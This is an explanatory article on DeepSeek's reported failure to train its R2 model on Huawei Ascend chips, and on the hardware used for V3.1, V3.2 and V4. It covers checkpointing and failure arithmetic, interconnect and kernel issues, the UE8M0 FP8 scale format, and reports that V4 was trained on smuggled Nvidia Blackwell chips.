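DeepSeek never released a model called R2. On the day of the Financial Times report, TechNode's *DeepSeek denies rumors of August launch for R2 AI model* (2025) reported that a person familiar with the company's plans had denied that R2 would appear between 15 and 30 August. DeepSeek had earlier denied a rumoured launch on 17 March. It released V3.1 on 21 August.

With V3.1, DeepSeek stopped offering a separate reasoning model. Developers requested reasoning models under the name "deepseek-reasoner". According to the *Change Log* for DeepSeek's developer service, that name led to R1 from January 2025 and to a revised version, R1-0528, from 28 May. The revision, which came out in the month when many people had expected R2, raised R1's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 70.0 to 87.5. From August the name led to V3.1's reasoning mode, and later to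 the same mode in V3.2 and V4-Flash. DeepSeek scheduled the name for retirement in July 2026. R2 does not appear in the log, which runs to 13 November 2026.

DeepSeek also removed the R1 label from its chatbot when V3.1 came out. Digital Watch reported that observers were debating whether the company had postponed or abandoned R2, and that DeepSeek had made no official statement. It had announced the upgrade only to a group of users on WeChat.

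V3.1 may have been R2 under another name, unless R2 was meant to be a newly pre-trained model. DeepSeek built V3.1 by continuing V3's pre-training on another 840 billion tokens, about 6% of the original amount, to help it handle longer texts. DeepSeek did not release a newly pre-trained model until V4 in April 2026, which The Information had described that January as a successor to V3. DeepSeek may have used some of its work on R2 in V3.1 or V4, but it has never published a technical paper on R2.

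## Why a training run can fail on chips that serve models well

No public source explains why DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend. Olcott and Wu's Financial Times story, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (2025), does report a general complaint from industry insiders that Chinese chips have "stability issues, slower inter-chip connectivity, and inferior software" compared with Nvidia's. The story mentions both Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, shortly before the complaint, so it may not be specifically about Ascend. insideHPC repeated it as a complaint about Huawei's processors.

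All three weaknesses do far more harm in training than in inference. But none makes training impossible, since Huawei and China Telecom both pre-trained very large models on Ascend chips in 2025.

### Stability

After a chip failure, engineers restart training from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's data. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each failure.

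The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from measurements of Ascend. Suppose that a chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, or about once in six years. A job on 10,000 chips then stops about every 5 hours. Suppose also that saving a checkpoint takes 5 minutes, during which training pauses. If S is the save time, F the average time between failures and T the time between checkpoints, the share of time lost is roughly

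S/T + T/(2F)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the time spent repeating lost work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when T = √(2 × S × F). Here T is √(2 × 5 × 300), or about 55 minutes, and each term is about 9%, so the job loses about 18% of its time, not counting restarts.

If chips fail ten times as often, the job stops every 30 minutes. The best checkpoint interval falls to about 17 minutes, and the formula gives a loss of 58%. That is somewhat too high, because the formula works well only when checkpoints are much more frequent than failures. A fuller calculation that assumes failures happen at random moments gives about 48%.

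| Illustrative job on 10,000 chips | Each chip fails every 50,000 hours | Each chip fails every 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best time between checkpoints | 55 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | about 18% | 48% to 58% |
| Useful time if each restart also takes 10 minutes | about 80% | about 40% |

In this example, ten times as many failures make the run take about twice as long. That is expensive, but the run still finishes.

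The figure of 50,000 hours is realistic for Nvidia chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. But rates vary widely, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours in jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or one per 8,100 chip-hours. No comparable figure for training on Ascend seems to be public, so it is hard to say whether Ascend chips are less stable, or by how much.

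DeepSeek also had a way to save that took much less time away from training. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), its paper on a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, describes how the chips copy their data to the servers' ordinary memory, usually every 5 minutes, and the servers write it to storage while training continues. A failure therefore destroys 2.5 minutes of work on average. In the example above, this loss would be less than 1% of training time with a failure every 5 hours, and about 8% with one every 30 minutes. Crashes alone are unlikely to have made DeepSeek's training run fail, unless they were extremely frequent or DeepSeek could not use its own checkpoint and storage software on the Ascend cluster.

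Restarts are harder to speed up, and they take longer on larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that opening the connections between chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 of Meta's GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. With 100,000 GPUs, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart after each, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. On 32,000 GPUs, they still trained for 95% to 97% of the time. A run the size of V3's, on 2,048 chips, would be far below the size at which restarts take up most of the time.

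Errors that don't crash the chip are probably more dangerous than errors that do. On DeepSeek's A100s, arithmetic and memory errors that the hardware failed to detect caused sudden jumps in the loss, and some models stopped learning. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

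DeepSeek tests every server in its A100 cluster weekly, including a check of every byte of GPU memory. It would have needed equivalent tests for the unfamiliar Ascend chips. Without them, its engineers could have spent weeks unsure whether a bad run came from a faulty chip, a software bug or the model itself.

### Links between chips

Engineers usually train many copies of a model at once, each on its own group of chips and its own share of the data. After the backward pass, each copy has its own gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to correct the weights. To keep the copies identical, the chips must add up the gradients from all of them before updating any weights, so every chip waits for the slowest one at every step.

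Huawei's first large training run of 2025 shows roughly how much data chips have to exchange in training. *Pangu Ultra* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that used 128 copies of a model with 135 billion weights. Each copy was split across 64 chips, so every chip held about 2.1 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the gradients on one chip take up about 4.2 gigabytes, and in a common method of adding them up across the copies, each chip sends about twice that. Each chip's link to other servers carried 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second, so the exchange would take at least a third of a second. Engineers can overlap some of the exchange with computation, but a link half as fast would double the time it takes.

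Small delays also add up as the number of chips grows. If each chip has a brief delay in one step out of 10,000, about 63% of steps on a 10,000-chip cluster will contain at least one delay. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect that China Telecom's engineers measured on Ascend. Background programs on the servers sometimes interrupted the processes that sent work to the chips. Keeping those programs separate from the processes raised throughput by 1% to 2% in small tests and by 10% to 15% on large clusters. A team that tested Ascend on a few dozen chips could easily have missed the problem.

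During inference, one slow chip delays only the requests its own group is handling. The largest group in Huawei's R1 tests had 160 chips.

In mixture-of-experts models, traffic between experts and uneven load on them add to these delays in both the forward and backward passes. The SuperPoD's fast network would speed up the traffic but not balance the load.

### Software

Training needs kernels for the backward pass, which inference never runs, so a chip can serve a model well even if those kernels are missing, slow or wrong. If one is missing, engineers have to write it or combine several standard kernels. The combination runs more slowly than a single kernel would, because each standard kernel reads its data from memory and writes its results back.

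*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang, Yin et al., 2025), Huawei's paper on a larger mixture-of-experts model, reports software improvements that raised throughput per chip by 58.7% on the same hardware. The largest gain, about 21 points, came from cutting delays on the servers' CPUs, which did not always send work to the Ascend chips fast enough. About 9.5 points came from fused kernels, including one that combined the experts' backward matrix multiplication with gradient accumulation.

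Wrong results are harder to deal with than slow ones. Computers round after each addition, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. Most of these differences are harmless, but the backward pass can magnify them. Liu and colleagues found an example in a kernel that multiplies a row of numbers together. Its backward version divides by those numbers, and when one was extremely small, the division made an acceptable rounding error unacceptably large. During training, such errors can build up in the weights and eventually show up as a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error.

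The engineers also describe a failure that no inference test would have caught. Before a training run on thousands of chips, they found that the same model's loss changed very differently on two makes of hardware. They gave both systems identical weights and data, and the first loss matched, so the forward pass was correct, but the backward pass differed. By comparing intermediate results, they found that the training software was applying weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, differently on the two systems. After they fixed this, the loss curves agreed.

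A loss spike alone does not show what caused it, so a team moving to new hardware would have to consider the model, the data, the kernels and the chips. Years of use by many laboratories have ruled out many of these possibilities on Nvidia's hardware. Yin and colleagues attribute the spikes in their early tests to unstable gradients in very deep models, not to the chips. Changing how each layer's output was rescaled removed the spikes in a test model with 13 billion weights.

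Ascend's software can also produce wrong results in inference. When Yu split a version of V4-Flash into two successive stages on different chips, the serving software merged several streams of data that should have stayed separate. This corrupted the output without causing a crash. Yu thinks nobody had noticed the error because the standard set-up for V4-Flash uses only one stage. Training runs of this size nearly always use several stages.

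### Large models trained on Ascend in 2025

Despite these problems, at least four technical papers from 2025 describe large models that developers pre-trained on Ascend.

| Model | Paper | Weights | Ascend chips | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 135 billion, all active | 8,192 | 13.2 trillion |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | May 2025 | 718 billion, 39 billion active | about 6,000 | Not given |
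| TeleChat2 (China Telecom) | July 2025 | 115 billion, all active | about 8,000 | 10 trillion |
| TeleChat3-MoE (China Telecom) | December 2025 | Up to 1,119 billion | 8,192 for the largest | Not given |

Pangu Ultra is the clearest evidence that Ascend chips could train large models. By the rule of thumb that computation scales with active weights times training tokens, its pre-training took more than three times as much computation as V3's and about 10% more than V4-Pro's. Huawei published the Pangu Ultra paper in April 2025, while DeepSeek was reportedly having trouble with R2.

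The run was also efficient. Huawei's engineers split the layers of each copy of the model across eight successive groups of chips, called stages, and sent 16 small batches through them at each step. The later stages are idle until the first batch reaches them, and the earlier ones run out of work before the last batch finishes. With p stages and n batches, the chips are idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + n) of the time, here 7/23, or 30%. The engineers then gave each stage six separate portions of the model instead of one continuous block, which cut the idle time to 6.8%. This and other tuning brought MFU to about 43%, and further work on kernels and data handling raised it above 52%.

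The paper reports no loss spikes during pre-training, and the finished model scored about the same as R1 on mathematics and science tests, so serious numerical errors are unlikely. But the paper gives little information about interruptions. It does not report how often chips failed, how long restarts took or how many days the run lasted, so the published results are consistent with either a low failure rate or a high one with fast recovery.

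Pangu Ultra MoE is a closer comparison for DeepSeek, since it is about the size of V3 and has a similar design. Huawei's engineers first reached an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips, then 30.0% on about 6,000. They overlapped about 95% of the communication with computation, and moved experts between chips during training to even out the load. Again, they do not report how they handled chip failures. They also do not report how many tokens they trained on, which is a larger gap because nobody outside Huawei can tell how long the cluster kept up this speed without that number.

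Their throughput figures show how slow Ascend was for this kind of model. The 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that speed, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 117 days, while DeepSeek needed 54 days on 2,048 H800s. Each H800 did the work of about six Ascend chips, partly because DeepSeek trained in FP8. Before the improvements, 4,000 Ascend chips processed 0.61 million tokens a second, and the same job would have taken 281 days. If DeepSeek started from a similar speed in early 2025, it could not have pre-trained a model of V3's size on 4,000 chips in time for a May launch, even if everything worked.

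China Telecom's models show that a company other than Huawei could also train on Ascend. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 115-billion-weight model trained with about twice the computation of V3. The larger TeleChat3 models use a mixture-of-experts design, like DeepSeek's. Their developers claim a high MFU but do not publish the figure. They had a lot of help from Huawei, which employs 17 of the TeleChat3 paper's 54 authors.

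All four papers come from Huawei or a large state-owned customer, and both had reasons to make Ascend look good. China Telecom has released its models' weights, so outsiders can check that the models work, but not how smoothly training went. Even so, the papers describe specific faults and repairs in enough detail to be credible. Large-scale pre-training on Ascend was possible in 2025, but it took many chips and a lot of specialized engineering.

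### Designing a model around the chip

Huawei trained a model of this size on Ascend, but DeepSeek reportedly could not. One possible reason is that Huawei designed its model for Ascend, while DeepSeek probably brought a design and software it had developed on Nvidia's chips. This is conjecture, since nobody has published R2's design or the cause of the failure.

Tang and colleagues chose Pangu Ultra MoE's dimensions by simulating about 10,000 possible models on the Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C. The 910B does arithmetic quickly relative to the speed of its memory and links, so they preferred wide layers, which do more arithmetic for each byte moved. They made matrix dimensions multiples of 256 so that the matrices, once split across several chips, would still divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the chip's matrix unit processes. They also chose a number of layers that was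 easy to distribute over the pipeline stages. In actual training, a step took 17.2 seconds, compared with 15.5 in the simulation.

But the shape of DeepSeek's model was probably not the main obstacle. One of the eight best candidates in Huawei's simulation had the same number of layers, layer width and number of experts as V3. The top candidate was the same except that its layers were about 7% wider. In the simulations, narrower layers reduced throughput by about 4% to 25%, which would slow a training run but not stop it.

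DeepSeek's training software would have been harder to move. Its method for V3 depended on FP8, which the 910B and 910C do not support natively. The method also ran two streams of work at once to hide the delay from traffic between experts. Tang and colleagues rejected that schedule because it doubled the memory needed for the weights. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips, while Huawei spread its own model's experts over 32 and kept most of the traffic inside each server. DeepSeek would have had to replace or rework each of these parts, and any new type of layer in R2 would have needed its own forward and backward kernels.

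Some repairs also needed access to the chip's firmware, its built-in software. Ascend chips save power by lowering their clock speed when they are running only very short operations. Mixture-of-experts training has many such operations, so the chips slowed down during China Telecom's runs. A firmware change raised throughput by 25% to 30% on 4,096 chips. A customer would struggle to find and fix this problem alone. The Huawei engineers at DeepSeek's office may have offered the same kind of help.

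TeleChat3 trained successfully on Ascend using latent attention, a method that DeepSeek developed on Nvidia hardware to shrink the key-value cache. This is evidence against giving too much weight to the hardware on which a design was developed. With enough time, engineers can evidently adapt at least some of DeepSeek's ideas to Ascend.

Huawei also had more reason than DeepSeek to persist with training on Ascend chips. It wanted to prove that its own chips could train large models, which made it worth spending months on the software and using several times as many chips. DeepSeek wanted to release R2 soon and already had Nvidia chips that ran its software, so it may have given up on a run that Huawei would have continued.

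## Smaller models on Ascend, the largest on Nvidia, August 2025 to April 2026

A week after the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Ascend, DeepSeek released V3.1 with a number format meant for future Chinese chips. It then reportedly decided to train some smaller models on Ascend and keep using Nvidia for the largest. DeepSeek probably followed that plan for V4, released in April 2026, although it seems never to have said publicly which chips it used.

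### The UE8M0 scale format

DeepSeek announced V3.1 on WeChat on 21 August 2025, saying that the model used a "UE8M0 FP8 Scale". In a comment under the post, it added that UE8M0 FP8 "is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. Investors took this as good news for the whole Chinese chip industry. Shares in the chip designer Cambricon rose by the daily limit to a record high, and those of SMIC, which manufactures chips for other companies, rose 14%.

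UE8M0 is a format for scales, not for the weights themselves. FP8 numbers cover a limited range, so the software divides each block of numbers by a scale before storing them and multiplies by the same scale when it uses them. The name describes the layout: unsigned (U), with eight bits for the exponent (E8) and none for the mantissa (M0), the part of an ordinary floating-point number that holds its digits. A stored code e, from 0 to 254, stands for the scale

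2^(e − 127)

so every scale is a power of two, from 2^−127 to 2^127. The one remaining code, 255, marks an invalid result.

Suppose a block contains the values 1,000, 96, 3 and 0.2, and the chip stores them in the common version of FP8, whose largest value is 448. The scale has to bring 1,000 down to 448 or less. An exact scale would be 1,000/448, or about 2.23, but UE8M0 has no code for that number. Dividing by 2 would leave 500, which is still too large, so the software uses a scale of 4 (code 129).

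| Original number | Divided by 4 | Nearest FP8 value | Multiplied by 4 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 96 | 24 | 24 | 96 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0508 | 0.203 |

The errors here, at most 2.4%, come from FP8's own rounding. Dividing by 4 adds no error because it only lowers each number's exponent by two. It leaves some of the range unused, since the largest stored value is 256 in a format that goes up to 448, but the chip can apply the scale without a full floating-point multiplication, as BestHub's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It's Boosting China's Next-Gen AI Chips* explains.

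Geopolitechs also reports that UE8M0 reduces memory bandwidth overhead by 75%. That is probably the saving on the scale alone, which shrinks from 32 bits to 8. A block of 128 FP8 numbers together with its scale shrinks by about 2%, from 1,056 bits to 1,032.

DeepSeek did not specify which company's chips it meant, according to Jiang's *DeepSeek's 'UE8M0 FP8' innovation seen as boost for China's AI self-sufficiency*. Many people thought of Huawei first. The 910C has no native support for FP8, so if DeepSeek meant a Huawei chip, it must have been from the later 950 series. But Geopolitechs cites a Chinese report that nearly all of the country's leading chipmakers were in talks with DeepSeek, and both Cambricon and Moore Threads already had chips that supported FP8. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) concluded that the markets had apparently misunderstood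 the comment.

*China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) described V3.1 as "specifically tuned to perform well on Chinese-made chips". That overstates what DeepSeek had done, because the chips were not yet on sale. DeepSeek had prepared the weights so that an FP8 chip with UE8M0 support could use them directly, whereas SiliconFlow had needed to convert R1 to INT8 for the 910C.

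The format is also no evidence that DeepSeek trained V3.1 on Chinese chips. On the model's information page, DeepSeek says it trained V3.1 with UE8M0 scales on both weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) for compatibility with microscaling formats, in which each small block of numbers shares a scale. Nvidia introduced microscaling in its Blackwell generation, according to LongPort's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?*. DeepSeek's kernel library for Nvidia GPUs already supported UE8M0. DeepSeek almost certainly trained V3.1 on Nvidia hardware, since the training used FP8.

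### The plan to train smaller models on Huawei chips

On 29 August 2025 The Information, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, reported that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek would use them for smaller models and continue to use Nvidia chips for its largest and most powerful ones. The decision followed government pressure on technology companies to use more Chinese chips.

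This is compatible with the Financial Times report, two weeks earlier, that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia to train R2. After a failure with a large model, a smaller one would be a sensible next step. It needs fewer chips, so there is less traffic between them and less chance that one will fail during the run. Engineers can also train the same small model on Nvidia and Ascend and compare the losses, which is how China Telecom's engineers found their weight-decay error. And without risking its next flagship, DeepSeek could show officials that it was training on Ascend.

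Nobody seems to have linked a released model to this plan. It may have led only to experiments, which DeepSeek runs routinely. Before training V3 in FP8, for example, it tested the method on two smaller models. Other possibilities are that DeepSeek dropped the plan or used "training" to mean short post-training runs.

Among the main models DeepSeek released afterwards, V3.2 is as large as V3, so it hardly counts as small. V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, is the most obvious candidate for a smaller model trained on Ascend. But by the usual rule of thumb, its pre-training took about three quarters as much computation as V3's, so it would have been a much harder test of the chips than "smaller models" suggests. DeepSeek also describes largely the same training set-up for V4-Flash and V4-Pro, and gives no sign that it trained the two on different makes of chip.

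### V3.2-Exp on Ascend from the first day

On 29 September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model built on V3.1-Terminus, an update of V3.1. The new model introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In the sparse version, a small component called the lightning indexer quickly scores the earlier tokens, and the full calculation runs only on the k tokens with the highest scores. If a text has 128,000 tokens and k is 2,000, the last token needs the full calculation for 2,000 earlier tokens instead of nearly 128,000.

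LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes this as a reduction from O(L²) to O(Lk), where L is the length of the text. The reduction applies to the main attention calculation. The indexer still scores all earlier tokens, but it does so in FP8 with little compute.

Chipmakers needed new kernels for both the indexer and the sparse calculation. Huawei had them ready at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025). Developers of vLLM-Ascend, a version of the serving program vLLM for Huawei's chips, posted instructions for installing the custom kernels, and Huawei's CANN team published a guide to running the model. Cambricon and another Chinese chipmaker, Hygon, also announced support. Writing kernels for a new kind of attention normally takes longer than a day, so DeepSeek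 probably gave these companies the design in advance.

DeepSeek's public contribution was more limited. In its instructions for the model, it listed ready-made software packages for two generations of Ascend servers, alongside those for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI350. It also published its own kernels in two versions, a more readable one in TileLang for research and one in CUDA built for speed. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2025) recommended TileLang for quick prototypes and did not mention Huawei.

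Among the launch-day commands that LMSYS published, the one for Nvidia's chips loaded DeepSeek's weights as they were, while the one for Ascend specified INT8. The Ascend command also turned off the reuse of cached results from earlier requests, which the Nvidia and AMD commands left on. Tom's Hardware somewhat overstated the compatibility when it wrote that users could deploy the same model on Nvidia and Chinese chips with minimal changes.

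The hardware requirements had hardly changed since V3. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the 8-bit version runs on 16 NPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each, either in one of Huawei's newer servers or split evenly across two older ones. The 16-bit version needs at least 32 of the older 910B chips, according to Ascend-SACT's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, a guide from Huawei's developer community.

According to Particle News' *DeepSeek releases open-source V3.2-Exp with sparse attention, cuts API prices*, Huawei claimed that for a 128,000-token input, the first output token arrived in under 2 seconds and each later one in under 30 milliseconds. That would be fast enough for almost any user, but an operator would also need to know how many chips this took and how many requests they were handling at once.

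A model with launch-day support can also run incorrectly. On 17 November DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code had contained an error since the release. The indexer and the main attention calculation need position data in different layouts, and the code had used the wrong layout for the indexer, which could make the model's answers worse. Engineers who adapted that code to another chip may have copied the mistake.

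All this work was for inference. It made DeepSeek's models easier to run on Ascend, but the engineers did not have to show that the chips could train a model with sparse attention.

### Reports about V4's training chips

While Huawei's engineers were adapting their software to V3.2, DeepSeek was reportedly developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's state-of-the-art Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. The Information reported this on 10 December 2025, citing six people with knowledge of the matter. According to them, smugglers sent the chips to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then took the servers apart and imported the pieces into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds, from the same report, that the smugglers waited until companies that develop server equipment had inspected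 the installations before taking the servers apart.

Several thousand Blackwells would have been enough. By the same rule of thumb, V4-Pro and V4-Flash together took about 3.7 times as much pre-training computation as V3, or roughly 9.9 million H800-hours at V3's efficiency. If one Blackwell does the work of two H800s, 4,000 Blackwells would need about 52 days. DeepSeek might also have managed with H800s alone. By one estimate it already had 10,000, enough to do the same work in about 41 days if it used them all at once. The amount of computation therefore suggests a large Nvidia cluster or something equivalent, but does not show which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used.

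The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* summarizes a January 2026 account in The Wall Street Journal. Insiders told the newspaper that DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers in 2025 for its new flagship model, but the results were not good enough. DeepSeek then switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for "some training tasks" and began to make progress.

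"Not good enough" could mean that training was too slow, that it kept crashing or that the model learned badly. The last of these would have been particularly hard to diagnose, because V4 was already difficult to train. *DeepSeek-V4* reports notable instability during training. When the loss jumped, engineers could go back to an earlier copy of the model, but the jumps returned. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing of tokens to experts seemed to make worse. It limited those values, and after each jump it temporarily used slightly older weights to choose the experts. On unfamiliar chips, engineers could easily have confused such jumps with the effects of a hardware fault.

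The third account came from a senior Trump administration official, who told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. In a follow-up Reuters story, the official also said DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's chips.

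The official would not say how the government knew this, so outsiders cannot check it. The claim also came during a political argument over chip exports. Some people in Washington wanted to let Chinese companies buy more Nvidia chips so that they would rely less on Huawei, others wanted stricter controls, and the administration still had to decide whether DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's H200. An official could have had reasons to exaggerate, but the US government may also have intelligence that journalists do not.

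Together, the three accounts make a fairly strong case that DeepSeek used Blackwells for at least part of V4's training. They came from three news organizations over about ten weeks, and The Information alone had six sources. Some of the sources may overlap, and the US official may have drawn partly on the earlier articles. Even so, the evidence is better than that for the Financial Times account of R2, which relied on three people. It is weaker on how much of the training DeepSeek did on Blackwells, because the Journal's phrase "some training tasks" is compatible with the use of older Nvidia chips as well, and even with a limited role for Chinese ones.

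### How the companies and governments replied

Nvidia's reply to The Information's report came closest to a denial. In a statement carried by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, the company said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. Smugglers supposedly built these to deceive Nvidia and its partners, then moved them elsewhere. Nvidia added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive." It gave Bloomberg a similar answer, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

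Nvidia was therefore questioning the smuggling method. It did not say which chips DeepSeek had used, and it may not know, since a company has little insight into where smuggled chips end up. It also had an interest in playing down the story, because the story gave its critics an argument for tighter export controls. When Reuters asked about the US official's claim in February, Nvidia declined to comment.

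The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes "expansive use of export controls" and the politicizing of trade and technology. Its statement did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters for either story, and Huawei did not respond for the second. DeepSeek seems not to have issued a public denial. Articles that mention a denial probably refer to Nvidia's statement, which concerns a different question.

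### The claim that DeepSeek trained V4 wholly on Ascend

DeepSeek released the V4 preview on 24 April 2026. The accompanying paper did not name the chips used to train the model, although DeepSeek had named the H800 for V3. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favours stricter export controls, pointed out the difference in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

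The omission is mild evidence that DeepSeek used banned chips. It could name the H800 openly because Nvidia had designed that chip for legal sale in China, but naming Blackwells would have meant admitting that it had chips prohibited by US rules. If DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascend, it would have had strong reason to say so, since the news would have pleased the Chinese government and been a triumph for Huawei. The US official had predicted that DeepSeek would announce this, but it made no such claim in the paper.

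The paper's technical details also suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek built V4's training software on the system it had developed for V3 and still trained in FP8. Its engineers checked their TileLang kernels bit for bit against hand-written CUDA versions. They call the training hardware a "GPU cluster", and elsewhere in the paper they use "GPU" for Nvidia's chips and "NPU" for Huawei's. DeepSeek could not have used this FP8 method on the 910C without major changes. The 950 series arrived too late for most of the work, since the model was already in development in 2025.

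The speed of Ascend training in 2025 makes the claim even less likely. Huawei reported a training rate for Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 chips. At that rate, adjusted for V4-Pro's larger number of active weights, training V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens would take about 330 days. DeepSeek could have shortened this considerably with more chips or better software, but nobody has reported that it had an Ascend cluster of the necessary size.

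The claim that DeepSeek trained V4 wholly on Ascend is therefore almost certainly false. Readers could have confused running V4 on Ascend chips with training it on them, because Huawei was prominent in the news about V4's inference. Reuters reported in February that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks to prepare their software for V4, and had not given Nvidia or AMD the same access. On 3 April The Information reported that V4 would "be able to run" on Huawei's latest chips, under a headline that called the model a victory for Huawei.

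Ascend chips may still have had some part in V4's post-training. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, software scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights. Generating the answers is inference. V4 spreads its experts over many chips, and DeepSeek tested its method for doing this on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. It could have generated the answers on Ascend chips and updated the weights on Nvidia chips, but no source reports that it did.

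### One failed attempt or two

The Journal's account resembles Olcott and Wu's in the Financial Times, but the two don't necessarily describe two separate failures to train on Ascend.

| | Financial Times, August 2025 | Wall Street Journal, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | R2 | New flagship, due within weeks |
| Chips DeepSeek tried | Huawei's Ascend | Huawei's and other Chinese chips |
| When | After R1's release in January 2025 | 2025 |
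| Result | No successful training run | Results not good enough |
| Afterwards | Nvidia for training, Ascend for inference | Nvidia for some training tasks |

The different names are not strong evidence of separate attempts. If R2 was meant to be a newly pre-trained model, the Financial Times and the Journal could have been describing the same project, one calling it R2 and the other the new flagship. If R2 was a reasoning model built on V3, it was a different project from V4.

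The timing suggests that DeepSeek made only one attempt. According to The Information, it had decided by 29 August 2025 to keep its largest models on Nvidia, so an attempt to train the flagship on Chinese chips most likely came before then, in the same months as the R2 attempt. DeepSeek may have tried again in the autumn, perhaps under renewed government pressure, but it would have had to reverse its decision and then change its mind again by December, when it was reportedly using Blackwells.

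The main difference is that the Journal's sources described tests with several companies' chips. DeepSeek may have compared Huawei's chips with others before committing to a larger run on Ascend, or turned to the others after that run failed. In either case, it seems most likely that the two newspapers were describing a single effort that lasted several months, and that their sources had seen different parts of it, though there is little evidence for this.

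If there were two attempts, Ascend looks worse, because DeepSeek's engineers would have had months of experience with the chips by the second one. Huawei's training software had also improved a great deal by mid-2025.

The Journal's account also makes it harder to blame Huawei alone. If chips from several Chinese makers fell short, part of the problem may have been DeepSeek's own training system, which its engineers had built around CUDA and FP8 and would have had to rework for any of those chips.

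## V4 on Ascend: what was shown for inference, April to July 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Huawei had software ready for it the same day, as it had for V3.2-Exp, but the two companies had worked together more closely on V4. DeepSeek had tested a central part of V4's inference software on Ascend, and it reportedly served some of its own users on Huawei's chips from launch day.

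### The release and Huawei's head start

The preview consisted of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) made a context of one million tokens standard across its official services and published both models' weights. V4-Pro's files take up 865 gigabytes and V4-Flash's 160, according to *DeepSeek V4—almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price* (Willison, 2026). That is little more than half a byte per weight, because DeepSeek stores most of the experts' weights in FP4, a 4-bit format. V4-Pro is still too large for a server with eight 96-gigabyte chips, so operators have to spread its experts over several servers.

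Reuters reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks' early access to V4 but gave Nvidia and AMD none. Its sources were two unnamed people, according to the version in The Standard. AI developers normally show a major model to the leading chipmakers before release, and DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff.

Reuters could not determine the reason for the change. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies thought it was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. Huawei may also simply have needed the time more. DeepSeek had most likely developed V4 on Nvidia chips, so many of the necessary CUDA kernels already existed.

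### Sending, computing and returning at the same time

In each mixture-of-experts layer of V4, every token goes to six routed experts, compared with eight in V3. The token is first sent to the chips that hold its experts (dispatch). Each expert then performs two rounds of matrix multiplication, and the chips send the results back (combine). If the chips run these steps one at a time, their arithmetic units are idle while data travels, and the network is idle during the multiplication.

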